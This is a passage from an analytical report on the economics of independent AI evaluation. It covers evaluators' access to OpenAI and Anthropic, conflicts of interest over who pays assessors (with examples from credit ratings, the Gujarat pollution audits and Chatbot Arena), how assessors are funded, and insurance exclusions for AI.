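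"Employee-like" is a vague standard, because companies also keep secrets from their own staff. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment teams is more useful because it specifies which employees. Still, an employee investigating a problem can usually ask a colleague about it without first checking a list, and the assessors at OpenAI apparently cannot. After the October dismissals, an approved list at least lets the employees on it know they are allowed to talk. But the employees OpenAI leaves off may be the ones with the most critical things to say.

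By early December Apollo was complaining about the pilot. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo had also planned to examine internal use of the models, so this would leave much of its plan undone. Nightingale's researchers said Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes reports no reply from OpenAI to Meinke's remark.

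The complaint became public within three weeks of the announcement because Apollo had insisted on the right to describe its limits. An assessor bound by the confidential 2025 contract terms might have had to stay silent. Readers of Apollo's eventual reports will at least know that the absence of bad findings may mean that Apollo lacked access.

### Competition between developers

Competition could in theory lead every developer to give evaluators access without government involvement. For example, four developers might have safeguards that would earn them $100 million, $80 million, $60 million and $40 million of business if outsiders could see them. While all four refuse access, outsiders assume each is average and give it $70 million of business. The best developer therefore gains $30 million by granting access. Outsiders then lower their estimate of the other three to $60 million, so the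 second-best gains $20 million by following. The third then gains $10 million, and outsiders can infer that the last one still refuses because its safeguards are the weakest.

If giving evaluators access costs $15 million in leaks and staff time, the process stops after two developers have granted it. The two with the weakest safeguards give no access, although the public most needs to know about them.

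The process also depends on outsiders noticing which companies refused and how much access the others gave. METR's agreement with the four developers made both harder to notice, because a company could leave silently and METR avoided comparing the companies. These concessions may have been needed to get all four to take part, but they also weakened the competitive pressure to do more.

A developer can also offer less access under the same name. Altman matched Anthropic's promise within days, when doing so required very little of OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI's terms were weaker than Anthropic's. Both companies could still tell customers that they had embedded evaluators, and few hospitals would know to ask whether those evaluators could read the company's Slack messages.

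Rivalry probably improved access in 2026, since KJZZ describes Altman's promise as following Anthropic's. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face incident, and California sued it in the week of the November announcement. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, and ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. So it is hard to say how much access OpenAI would have offered in response to Anthropic alone.

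Evaluators also compete with each other for work, which strengthens the developers' position. Experts told Reuters they were concerned about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. An evaluator that insists on meeting any employee it likes may lose the work to one that does not. Apollo argued in September that outside testing needs access equal to an employee's, but accepted much less from OpenAI in November. Apollo may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none, but its agreement gave OpenAI less reason to offer more.

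### A public broker

Two government institutes that test frontier models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have obtained access through voluntary agreements. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says CAISI had been evaluating the company's models for more than a year for abilities relevant to national security, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. CAISI also received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer. It used this access to learn how the system worked, and later found two security flaws in the released version. OpenAI's work with the institutes also included joint tests of its safeguards against biological misuse.

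These results are useful, though OpenAI chose which ones to describe. A government institute may obtain secrets more easily than a private evaluator, because it has national security expertise and no commercial reason to work for a rival. But an institute that gets access by agreement is in much the same bargaining position as METR, because the developer can still decide what to show it and whether to keep giving it access.

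Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get large teams of examiners with decades of established practice, while METR has six people to cover a frontier developer, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thinks the team will spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. The comparison is also weak because a bank cannot refuse its inspectors, whereas Anthropic invited METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

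A public broker could arrange access for private evaluators on standard terms instead of doing all the testing itself. It could choose the evaluator, define the grounds for redaction and require the same contact with staff at every company, which would make the results easier to compare. It could also settle disputes over redactions by having an official read the full report. METR can tell the public that it disagrees with a redaction but cannot reveal the missing text, so readers cannot judge who is right.

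Private parties could standardize some access terms without a government. Apollo and METR have published proposals, and Anthropic's tiers could become a template for other developers. Standard terms would save each evaluator from negotiating alone and make weak offers easier to spot.

But standard terms do not help if a developer prefers to refuse them. Even if a public broker made the introduction, the developer with a 20% chance of a damaging report would still expect to lose $9 million by admitting an evaluator without a veto. It would agree only if refusing cost more. Brundage and colleagues suggest making audits a condition of selling to governments. If refusal meant losing a public contract worth $15 million in profit, the developer would admit the evaluator without the government having to force it. A developer with a 30% chance of a damaging report would expect to lose $21 million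 by admitting the evaluator, so it would give up the contract instead.

A public broker would also bring new risks. It would know the secrets of several developers, so a leak could do more damage than one at METR. The government that suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 might also pressure a broker to delay an inconvenient report. An evaluator would therefore still need the right to publish without the broker's approval, subject to the same narrow redactions that METR negotiated with Anthropic.

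## Who pays the assessor and what the assessor reveals

An evaluator with good access and the right to publish still has to cover its costs, and its sources of income can affect what readers learn. Even if an assurance market has many customers and profitable assessors, the public may learn very little from it.

### The empty certificate

Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) showed that this can happen even when the assessor is honest and its tests are perfect. Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a product of quality 70 is worth $70 to a buyer. Sellers know the quality of their products, but buyers don't. The market's only certifier can measure quality exactly at no cost, and it announces in advance what it will charge and what it will publish.

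Suppose a certifier charges $49 and publishes only the word "certified", which it gives to every product that applies. If buyers assume that any uncertified product is worthless, they will pay nothing for it. If every seller applies, certified products have an average quality of 50, so each sells for $50. Each seller then makes $1 by applying and nothing otherwise, so they all apply, even the seller whose product is worthless. The certifier can raise its fee almost to $50 and collect nearly the whole value of the market, although buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

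Publishing exact scores would earn the certifier at most a quarter as much as the empty certificate. The most profitable fee would be $25, which would leave a seller of quality 50 with $25 after paying for a score. Sellers below 50 would do better without one, because uncertified products would range in quality from 0 to 50 and sell for $25. Only the top half of sellers would apply, so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 across all sellers.

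The result depends on several assumptions. One is that every product is worth selling at the average price, so information changes who gets the money but not which goods are sold. In Akerlof's used-car market, the owner of an excellent car would refuse an average price, and a certificate that reveals nothing would not change that, so a certifier could earn more by revealing something. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, add that Lizzeri's certifier must charge the same fee whatever it finds. If it could charge more for a better certificate, it would earn the most by revealing everything.

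An assessor can sell a certificate that reveals nothing only if buyers also think badly of uncertified products. A hospital that has never heard of a certificate will not think worse of a vendor for lacking it, so a new AI assessor could not sell an empty one for long. The danger is greater with an established monopoly, which a government could create by accident if it made one body's certificate compulsory and let that body decide how much to publish.

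Lizzeri also found that competition can lead to full disclosure. Suppose the first certifier charges $10 for its empty certificate and a rival charges $10 for an exact score. A seller of quality 90 keeps $40 with the first and $80 with the second, so it switches, as does every seller above 50. The average quality behind the empty certificate falls to 25, so sellers above 25 switch too. This continues until only sellers with very poor products have no score.

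Competition helps in this example because buyers understand the difference between the two certificates and both certifiers tell the truth. The first condition did not hold for rival shipping registers, because merchants could not easily tell which was more accurate. When assessors can slant their findings, competition may reward the most lenient.

AI developers also differ from Lizzeri's sellers because they often do not know how good their own products are. *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz 2026) studies sellers who only partly know their product's quality. In the model, a monopoly certifier reveals everything the seller already knows but limits tests that would discover something new.

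A certifier can reveal what a seller knows without testing anything, by offering the same certificate at many prices. A confident seller pays more, and buyers infer its confidence from the price it paid. It is harder for the certifier to profit from new test results. If it offers doubtful sellers a thorough test at a low price, confident sellers will want the test too, because they expect to pass. The certifier then has to offer confident sellers a better deal to keep them on the expensive option.

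In one of their examples, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. The average sale is worth 0.25 units without a certifier and would be worth 0.5 with perfect information. The most profitable set of certificates raises the value to about 0.33 and includes no informative tests. A dominant AI auditor with similar incentives might accurately report what developers already believe about their models but do little to find out whether those beliefs are correct.

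### Should the seller or the buyer pay?

Stahl and Strausz conclude that, if the assessor is honest, the party being assessed should pay for the assessment rather than the people who rely on it.

In an invented example that follows their model, a good AI product is worth $100,000 to a hospital and costs its vendor $60,000 to supply. A bad one is worth $20,000 and costs nothing to supply. Good products make up 40% of the total, so a hospital expects an unknown product to be worth $52,000. That is less than the $60,000 a good one costs to supply, so only bad products reach the market.

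If vendors can pay for certification, a good vendor will pay up to $40,000 for a certificate and then sell its product for $100,000. A bad vendor will not buy one. The hospital therefore learns the quality of every product, even those nobody has assessed, because it can infer that a product without a certificate is bad.

If only hospitals can pay the assessor, they can't infer anything about a vendor from a missing certificate. Some bad vendors will ask the price of a good product and hope the hospital doesn't check. If hospitals checked every time, bad vendors would stop bluffing, and hospitals would be paying to confirm what they already knew. So hospitals check some of the time, and some bad products go undetected.

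The assessor also profits from buyers' uncertainty. Suppose the vendor asks $60,000. A hospital that is sure the product is good, or sure it is bad, has no use for a check. At even odds, a check is worth $20,000, because half the time it leads to a purchase worth $40,000 more than the price, and otherwise the hospital doesn't buy. Stahl and Strausz find that an assessor paid by buyers will set its fee to keep them as uncertain as possible. Because assessors earn more from sellers anyway, Stahl and Strausz conclude that governments don't need to regulate who pays. They make an exception for assessments subsidized to sell below cost, where payment by buyers may be better for society.

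All this leaves out the possibility that the payer corrupts the assessor. Stahl and Strausz acknowledge this as a primary concern, but argue that a bad seller would like to bribe the assessor whoever pays the fee. That is true of bribes, but a seller who pays the fee can also apply pressure legally, by taking next year's business elsewhere.

The same concern counts against charging more for a better certificate, which was the way to avoid Lizzeri's result. Such fees would encourage disclosure if the assessor were perfectly honest, but they would encourage an ordinary assessor to give good grades. In September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter saying that evaluators should accept no payment that depends on their findings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

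### When reputation keeps an assessor honest

An assessor that gives undeserved good grades risks its reputation. In another hypothetical case, an assessor finds a serious fault in a client's safeguards. The client is worth $3 million to the assessor and will leave if the report mentions the fault. The assessor also has other future business worth $20 million, all of which it will lose if outsiders discover that it hid the fault.

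If the chance of discovery is 10%, a lenient report costs the assessor $2 million on average and saves $3 million, so leniency pays. At 20%, the expected cost rises to $4 million, and the assessor does better by being honest. The break-even point is 15%.

The chance that someone will discover an auditor's mistake depends on the kind of fault it missed. Doctors may notice frequent errors in clinical notes within months, but a weakness that a criminal might exploit once in twenty years may go unnoticed until after the people who signed the report have retired. Concern for reputation therefore gives auditors the most reason to catch ordinary failures, which customers already have some reason to pay to prevent.

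Losing a large client also hurts an assessor more. If the client in the example were worth $12 million, discovery would have to be more than 60% likely to keep the assessor honest. Assessors of frontier models probably depend more on each client, because only a handful of companies train such models, while an assessor of hospital software can have hundreds of clients.

An auditor may protect a client even when it has a great deal of other business. Enron, an American energy company, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and it collapsed soon after Enron did. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points to the consulting fees that Andersen earned from Enron alongside its audit. Protecting Enron was a very bad decision for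 the firm as a whole. But the partners who handled Enron had much more to gain from keeping it as a client than its share of the firm's revenue would suggest, and the harm from exposure fell on some 85,000 colleagues.

Koivula and Tlaie list other ties that could lead an assessor to soften a report on an AI company, such as owning shares in the company or hoping to work there. The assessor may do this without lying, just by giving the client the benefit of the doubt on a close question.

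### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies had valuable reputations too. According to *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities, which paid investors out of large bundles of home loans, between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

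The downgrades do not prove that fees were to blame, because many banks and investors with their own money at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. Better evidence about fees comes from the 1970s, when two agencies switched at different times from charging investors to charging issuers.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the grades that Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) gave to the same corporate bonds. When Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's grades were lower. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its grades rose and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect a higher fee or the bond was of lower quality. Greater optimism at S&P about the economy would not easily explain this pattern.

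The pressure was probably stronger in the mortgage market than in the corporate bond market. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so no single one matters much to a rating agency. But when the Securities and Exchange Commission examined the agencies in 2008, it found that 12 firms had arranged about 80% of the subprime mortgage deals in its sample. An agency that annoyed one of them could lose a noticeable part of its income. Assessors of frontier AI have even fewer potential clients.

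An issuer could also ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous one. Investors never saw the other opinions. This practice, known as ratings shopping, can inflate published grades even if every agency gives its sincere opinion.

### Choosing the best score

AI developers have been able to do something similar with a public ranking. Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, much as chess federations rate players, and developers advertise high rankings.

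*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose luck moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). On average, a company that tests one version will get the correct score, while one that tests 27 identical versions and publishes the best score will overstate its model by about 20 points. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many versions the company tried.

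Large companies also received more data from the site, which they could use to train models that would win more of its votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received about 30%.

The operators of Chatbot Arena disputed parts of the analysis and said private testing was open to every developer. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking. The statistical effect of publishing only the best score does not depend on either side's motives, though its size depends on how much the versions really differ.

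Meta's advertised score also came from an experimental version of Llama 4 designed for conversation, not the version the public could download. Stahl and Strausz describe a similar problem in German consumer testing. Stiftung Warentest, which receives a state subsidy, used to order products directly from their makers. It found that makers were manipulating the samples, so it now buys products in shops. AI evaluators cannot buy an unreleased model this way.

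Buyers cannot penalize a company for hiding a score if they do not know the test took place. An organization that runs a ranking could solve most of this problem by requiring developers to register each test beforehand and publishing every score.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing how auditors are paid can make them more truthful comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

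Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
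- Independent engineers revisited some of the plants to repeat the auditors' measurements, which are known as back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the back-checks.

Reports under the old system were largely made up. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine airborne particles), when the true figure was 59%. Many reported readings were just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people.

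The plants also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. They had apparently been relying on false reports and decided that it was cheaper to clean up than to report their true emissions to the regulator. Gujarat adopted random assignment in 2015.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Random assignment and central payment remove the auditor's reason to please the plant, but only back-checks and bonuses give it a reason to work hard.

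In the earlier reputation example, back-checks alone could be enough. If an inspector repeated one assessment in ten and always caught any leniency in it, the chance of discovery would rise from 10% to 19%, above the 15% needed.

Back-checks would be harder to interpret in AI. An engineer can put a second instrument in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. But two honest evaluators of an AI model may get very different results if one is better at drawing out its abilities, or if they score cheating differently. METR produced two very different estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same tests. A disagreement between an AI evaluator and a back-checker would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty, at least until evaluation methods are more settled.

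The Gujarat audits also had the backing of a regulator that could punish plants. If nobody acts on a true report, a company has less reason to change its behaviour.

### Who funds AI assessors

AI assessors already get their money from several kinds of backers, who want them to examine different risks.

| Assessor | Main source of money | What it examines | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
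| METR | Donations | Whether developers could lose control of their AI | It needs access and free computing from developers |
| Vals AI | Investors | How well models do tasks in particular industries | It has to earn a return |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Anthropic's models and safeguards | The company it assesses pays it, and Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| AVERI | Donations | How to audit frontier developers | Some donors would gain from more audits, and others work for AI companies |

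METR accepts no payment for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. CNBC (2026) compares this with the $13.6 million in contributions that METR reported to the American tax authorities for all of 2024. The comparison probably overstates the growth in METR's annual income, since donors often pay a commitment over several years, but METR clearly has much more funding than it had before.

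METR's donors include foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, had earlier said in an online post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations if they came from people below the senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

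Donors have partly solved the problem of audits that customers will not fund. A donor who cares about the victims of criminal misuse, for example, can pay for the $2 million audit that hospitals would not. But funding depends on what a few donors worry about, and they can stop giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a single grant of $22.7 million that the grant-maker Coefficient Giving made in October 2026 to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress. An organisation with one such backer may be independent of AI companies but not of its donor's view of AI.

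METR refuses fees but is still not fully independent of developers. It uses large amounts of free computing from them and says its work relies on good relationships with them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes a METR disclosure that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms. METR also disclosed that it shared a research centre with some employees of AI companies, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with such employees. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

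Some of these ties would be hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths. A rule that excluded everyone with a friend at an AI company might leave only evaluators who could not understand what they were evaluating.

Vals AI, a commercial company, builds tests of how well models perform tasks in particular industries. CNBC reports that it announced $40 million of investment in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 that year. Businesses have good reason to want such tests because a law firm, for example, loses money if it chooses a model that misreads contracts. Investors have less reason to fund tests for dangers to people who will never be customers.

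Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, has the most direct link to a developer. On 18 September 2026, Anthropic said that Faculty's staff would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $200 million a year, nearly three times METR's total commitments from its six months of fundraising.

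The two companies also do other business together. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on its Claude models, as part of a partnership to sell Claude to large organisations. A harsh report by Faculty could therefore endanger this partnership as well as Faculty's fee, just as a harsh audit of Enron could have endangered Andersen's consulting work there. The researchers' letter, published on the same day as the Faculty deal, said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies, a condition Accenture does not appear to meet.

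Accenture has a large reputation to protect and many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic far more easily than a small evaluator. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether its staff are using that freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be independent, and names Accenture, METR and SecureBio as evaluators the company works with. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources.

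The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit that promotes audits of frontier developers. Its founder, Miles Brundage, formerly led policy research at OpenAI and is the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million target. Its donors included the insurer AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies, whose money METR would refuse.

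An AI insurer has a sound reason to support better audits, since they could help it set prices and avoid losses. It also gains if people come to see audits and insurance as necessary. Brundage expects insurers to play an important part in making companies accept audits. He may well be right, but readers should know that one of his donors is an AI insurer that would profit if this happened.

An insurer cares only about the losses it covers, which may not include cyberattacks on third parties. A developer that funds its own assessor cares mainly about losses it would bear, though it may also want to protect its reputation or avoid regulation. Insurers, developers and donors may all give little attention to harms that are too small for donors to treat as catastrophes and that fall on people with no say in the purchase, such as when a hiring tool wrongly rejects good applicants.

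### Ways to change the incentives

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and several AI evaluators have adopted a standard, AEF-1, for disclosing testing conditions and conflicts of interest. According to NPR, SecureBio disclosed under this standard that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing for its Astra model, but that SecureBio received four. The standard says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Readers of the disclosure know to place less weight on the findings, but SecureBio still had only four days to test the model.

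Poo
led fees would make assessors more independent. Four developers could each pay $5 million a year into a fund that an independent board would use to hire assessors. An assessor that upset one developer would not lose its income. But if the pool were voluntary, that developer could threaten to withdraw, and the company with the weakest safeguards would have the most reason to. A compulsory levy avoids this problem. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a body to inspect auditors and funded it mainly through a levy on listed companies.

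A pool of assessors does little if developers can still choose from it. Random assignment removes that choice. In the reputation example, the client could no longer punish an honest report by leaving, so the assessor would gain nothing by being lenient. The US Senate voted in 2010 for a board that would assign rating agencies to complex securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers kept the right to choose their agencies.

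Random assignment would suit products such as clinical AI agents, because there are many vendors and the tests could be similar. Frontier AI has few assessors, and they specialise, so a lottery among all of them could send an expert in biological weapons to examine a company's monitoring of its coding agents. A draw between two or three qualified teams in each subject would be more practical. It would still weaken the developer's control, provided that the developer had to give the same access to whichever team was chosen. Otherwise, the developer could give friendly evaluators generous access and punish others with delays, without changing their fees.

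Users could pay instead, as investors did for Moody's early ratings. This works best when many people want the same result and the assessor can stop buyers from sharing it for free. It does not guarantee strict grades, because users may want generous ones too. Before 2008, some fund managers could buy only highly rated securities but wanted higher interest, so generous grades suited them. Users also will not pay much to learn about dangers to other people.

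Rotation requires a company to change its assessor every few years. Suppose the $3 million client would bring in $1 million a year for three years, but a rule forces it to change assessors after the first year. Leniency then saves the assessor only $1 million, so the 10% chance of discovery, which costs it $2 million on average, is enough to deter it. The next assessor may also find what the last one hid. But each new team has to spend months learning how the company works. American rules require a listed company to change the lead partner on its audit every five years but let it keep the same audit firm, which preserves some of this knowledge. If there are only a few AI evaluators to rotate between, each might also hesitate to criticise a predecessor that would soon be reviewing its own work.

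Liability makes a false report more expensive. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the assessor in the example must expect to pay more than $10 million in damages if caught, on top of its $20 million of lost business, before honesty is more profitable. The threat of losing a licence from a public body would have a similar effect. But a small nonprofit might be unable to pay such damages, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed even Accenture's resources. Courts would also have to distinguish a dishonest report from an honest mistake, which is difficult when good evaluators disagree. An assessor that fears being sued for any mistake can protect itself by claiming less, as American auditors did after 1932. A frontier AI auditor might likewise certify that a developer had followed its own safety policy but decline to say whether the model was safe.

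## Insurance for businesses that deploy AI

An insurer that has to pay when a client's AI agent causes a covered loss has a strong reason to examine the agent carefully. But many insurers already cover AI without examining it, under policies that do not mention AI.

### How an insurer underwrites a policy

Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a client, at what price and on what terms. Suppose the vendor of the hospital's AI agent wants $1 million of liability cover, which would pay damages and legal costs if someone sued over the agent's mistakes.

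The vendor first fills in an application, in which the insurer may ask which model the agent uses, how many consultations it handles and whether a doctor approves each prescription. Answering these questions can make the vendor safer if it notices a use of AI that nobody was checking. But *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report by the think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, which found that insurers collected little data on how clients used AI. Beazley's underwriters now ask structured questions about clients' AI use before they offer cover.

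The insurer, or someone it hires, may then test the agent in simulated consultations. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on such simulations, which amount to an audit. Before the policy begins, the vendor can fix any faults the tests reveal.

The insurer next sets a premium. If it expects a 2% chance of a $1 million claim each year, the average cost is $20,000, and it might charge $30,000 to cover its expenses and profit as well. Suppose having a doctor approve every prescription would halve the risk, and the insurer would then charge $15,000. The vendor would add the approval step if it cost less than $15,000 a year. Without the discount, an insured vendor has little financial reason to add the step, because the insurer pays for most accidents. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

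The policy's conditions can reduce moral hazard. The insurer can require the vendor to keep the approval step and make the vendor pay the first $100,000 of any loss.

When a patient sues a client, the insurer investigates and may learn, for example, that the client's AI agent confuses two drug names. It can then warn its other clients or ask them to test for the same fault. This takes time, since one client has to suffer a loss before the others can learn from it.

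Insurers struggle to set the right premium because they have few past losses to work from. CSIS contrasts the C$812 that a chatbot's false promise cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and concludes that AI losses have no stable average. This comparison exaggerates the difficulty for insurers of deployers, because the settlement concerned a developer's training data. But an insurer of clinical agents still has little evidence on whether 2% is the right estimate.

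### Silent cover

Insurers call cover "silent" when the policy neither mentions AI nor excludes it. For example, a technology company's policy might pay when an AI-enabled service fails, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is silent, according to Hindustan Times.

Silent cover may protect a deployer, but it does little to make the deployer safer, because the insurer has not asked about the AI, tested it or adjusted the premium for it. The deployer also can't be sure that the insurer will pay. If the clinical agent invents a drug allergy, the vendor's insurers could argue over whether this was a professional error, a defective product or a failure of data security, each of which may fall under a different policy.

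Deployers need the protection partly because developers limit what they will pay. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A vendor that had paid $200,000 over that period and owed a patient $1 million could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI. Large developers offer broader protection against intellectual property claims, but CSIS notes that this does not extend to bodily injury or discrimination.

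### Exclusions

Insurers have begun trying to end silent cover. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American each asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary corporate policies, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that generative AI could lead to more claims over time, but that the company had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

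Berkley's wording is especially broad, excluding claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products that merely incorporate it. CSIS warns that a company could lose its cover just because the person suing it alleges that AI was involved, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Berkley designed the exclusion for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and people who manage money for others.

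Verisk's standard exclusions for commercial general liability policies took effect in January 2026. Businesses buy these policies to cover injuries and damage to outsiders. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes policy forms for much of the American insurance industry.

| Verisk form | What it excludes when the loss arises from generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
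| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products or completed work |

The words "arising from" can make an AI exclusion broad. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes) includes a researcher's example of a building contractor who uses AI for a single estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If that estimate contributes to a later accident, the exclusion could apply to the claim.

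### How many policies actually exclude AI?

An insurer with approval to use an exclusion may never use it. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big “I”, an association of American insurance agents, calls such an exclusion a "back-pocket tool". Insurers often seek approval early to keep their options open, then add the exclusion only to policies for clients they consider risky.

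Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state records of generative AI exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. These are records of forms, so they don't show how many policies contain the exclusions. An insurer could account for forty records by filing one form in forty states without adding it to any policy, or could add one approved form to thousands of policies.

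Reports also differ on how often regulators approve the exclusions. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a finding by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers. Insuraviews, which analyses filings, found an approval rate of just over 41% in early 2026, but a rejection rate below 1%. Many of the remaining requests may have been awaiting a decision. Both sets of figures suggest that regulators seldom refuse requests, but neither shows how many businesses have lost cover.

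Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. In Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, lawyers who advise policyholders described the use of AI exclusions as limited so far. By November, Lucas (2026) was reporting in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

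Competition may slow the spread of AI exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI avoids some claims but may lose clients who use AI in much of their work. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told leading insurers that it would advise its clients to look for other insurers if theirs imposed AI exclusions. A large client with a good broker may be able to refuse an exclusion that a small contractor does not notice.

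### What the specialists sell

Other insurers sell affirmative cover, which expressly includes AI losses. Four of the best-known products differ in what has to go wrong before the insurer pays.

| Seller | What it covers | What it tests or measures | Who carries the risk | Limit per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed target | The system's accuracy or error rate | Munich Re, with some shared through Mosaic | $50 million |
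| Armilla | Poor performance, false outputs and breaches of regulations | Its warranty pricing draws on published lists of AI threats | Insurers including Chaucer and Axis Capital | $25 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | Not reported | Lloyd's-backed insurers | Not reported |
| AIUC | False outputs, infringement and data leaks by AI agents | Performance against its AIUC-1 standard | Lloyd's-backed insurers | $50 million |

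Munich Re has sold its aiSure product since 2018. Suppose the clinical vendor guarantees hospitals that no more than 2% of the agent's notes will contain an error. If the true rate is 5%, the vendor owes the hospitals compensation, and Munich Re backs the guarantee. The hospitals do not need to win a lawsuit to be paid, and the target gives both sides a clear test. But because the target is an average, the agent could meet it even if one of its errors killed a patient.

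Testudo's policy covers lawsuits, so it could pay that patient's claim even if the agent performed well on average. It pays for claims made while it is in force, so if the patient sued two years later, the vendor would need a policy in force then.

Armilla, Testudo and AIUC are managing general agents, which means they design and sell policies while other insurers carry most of the risk. Such agents usually earn a commission on sales, whereas Hartford Steam Boiler paid for explosions in the boilers it had approved. The agents may therefore have less reason than Hartford did to reject a profitable but dangerous client, although the insurers behind them can end the arrangement if claims are too high.

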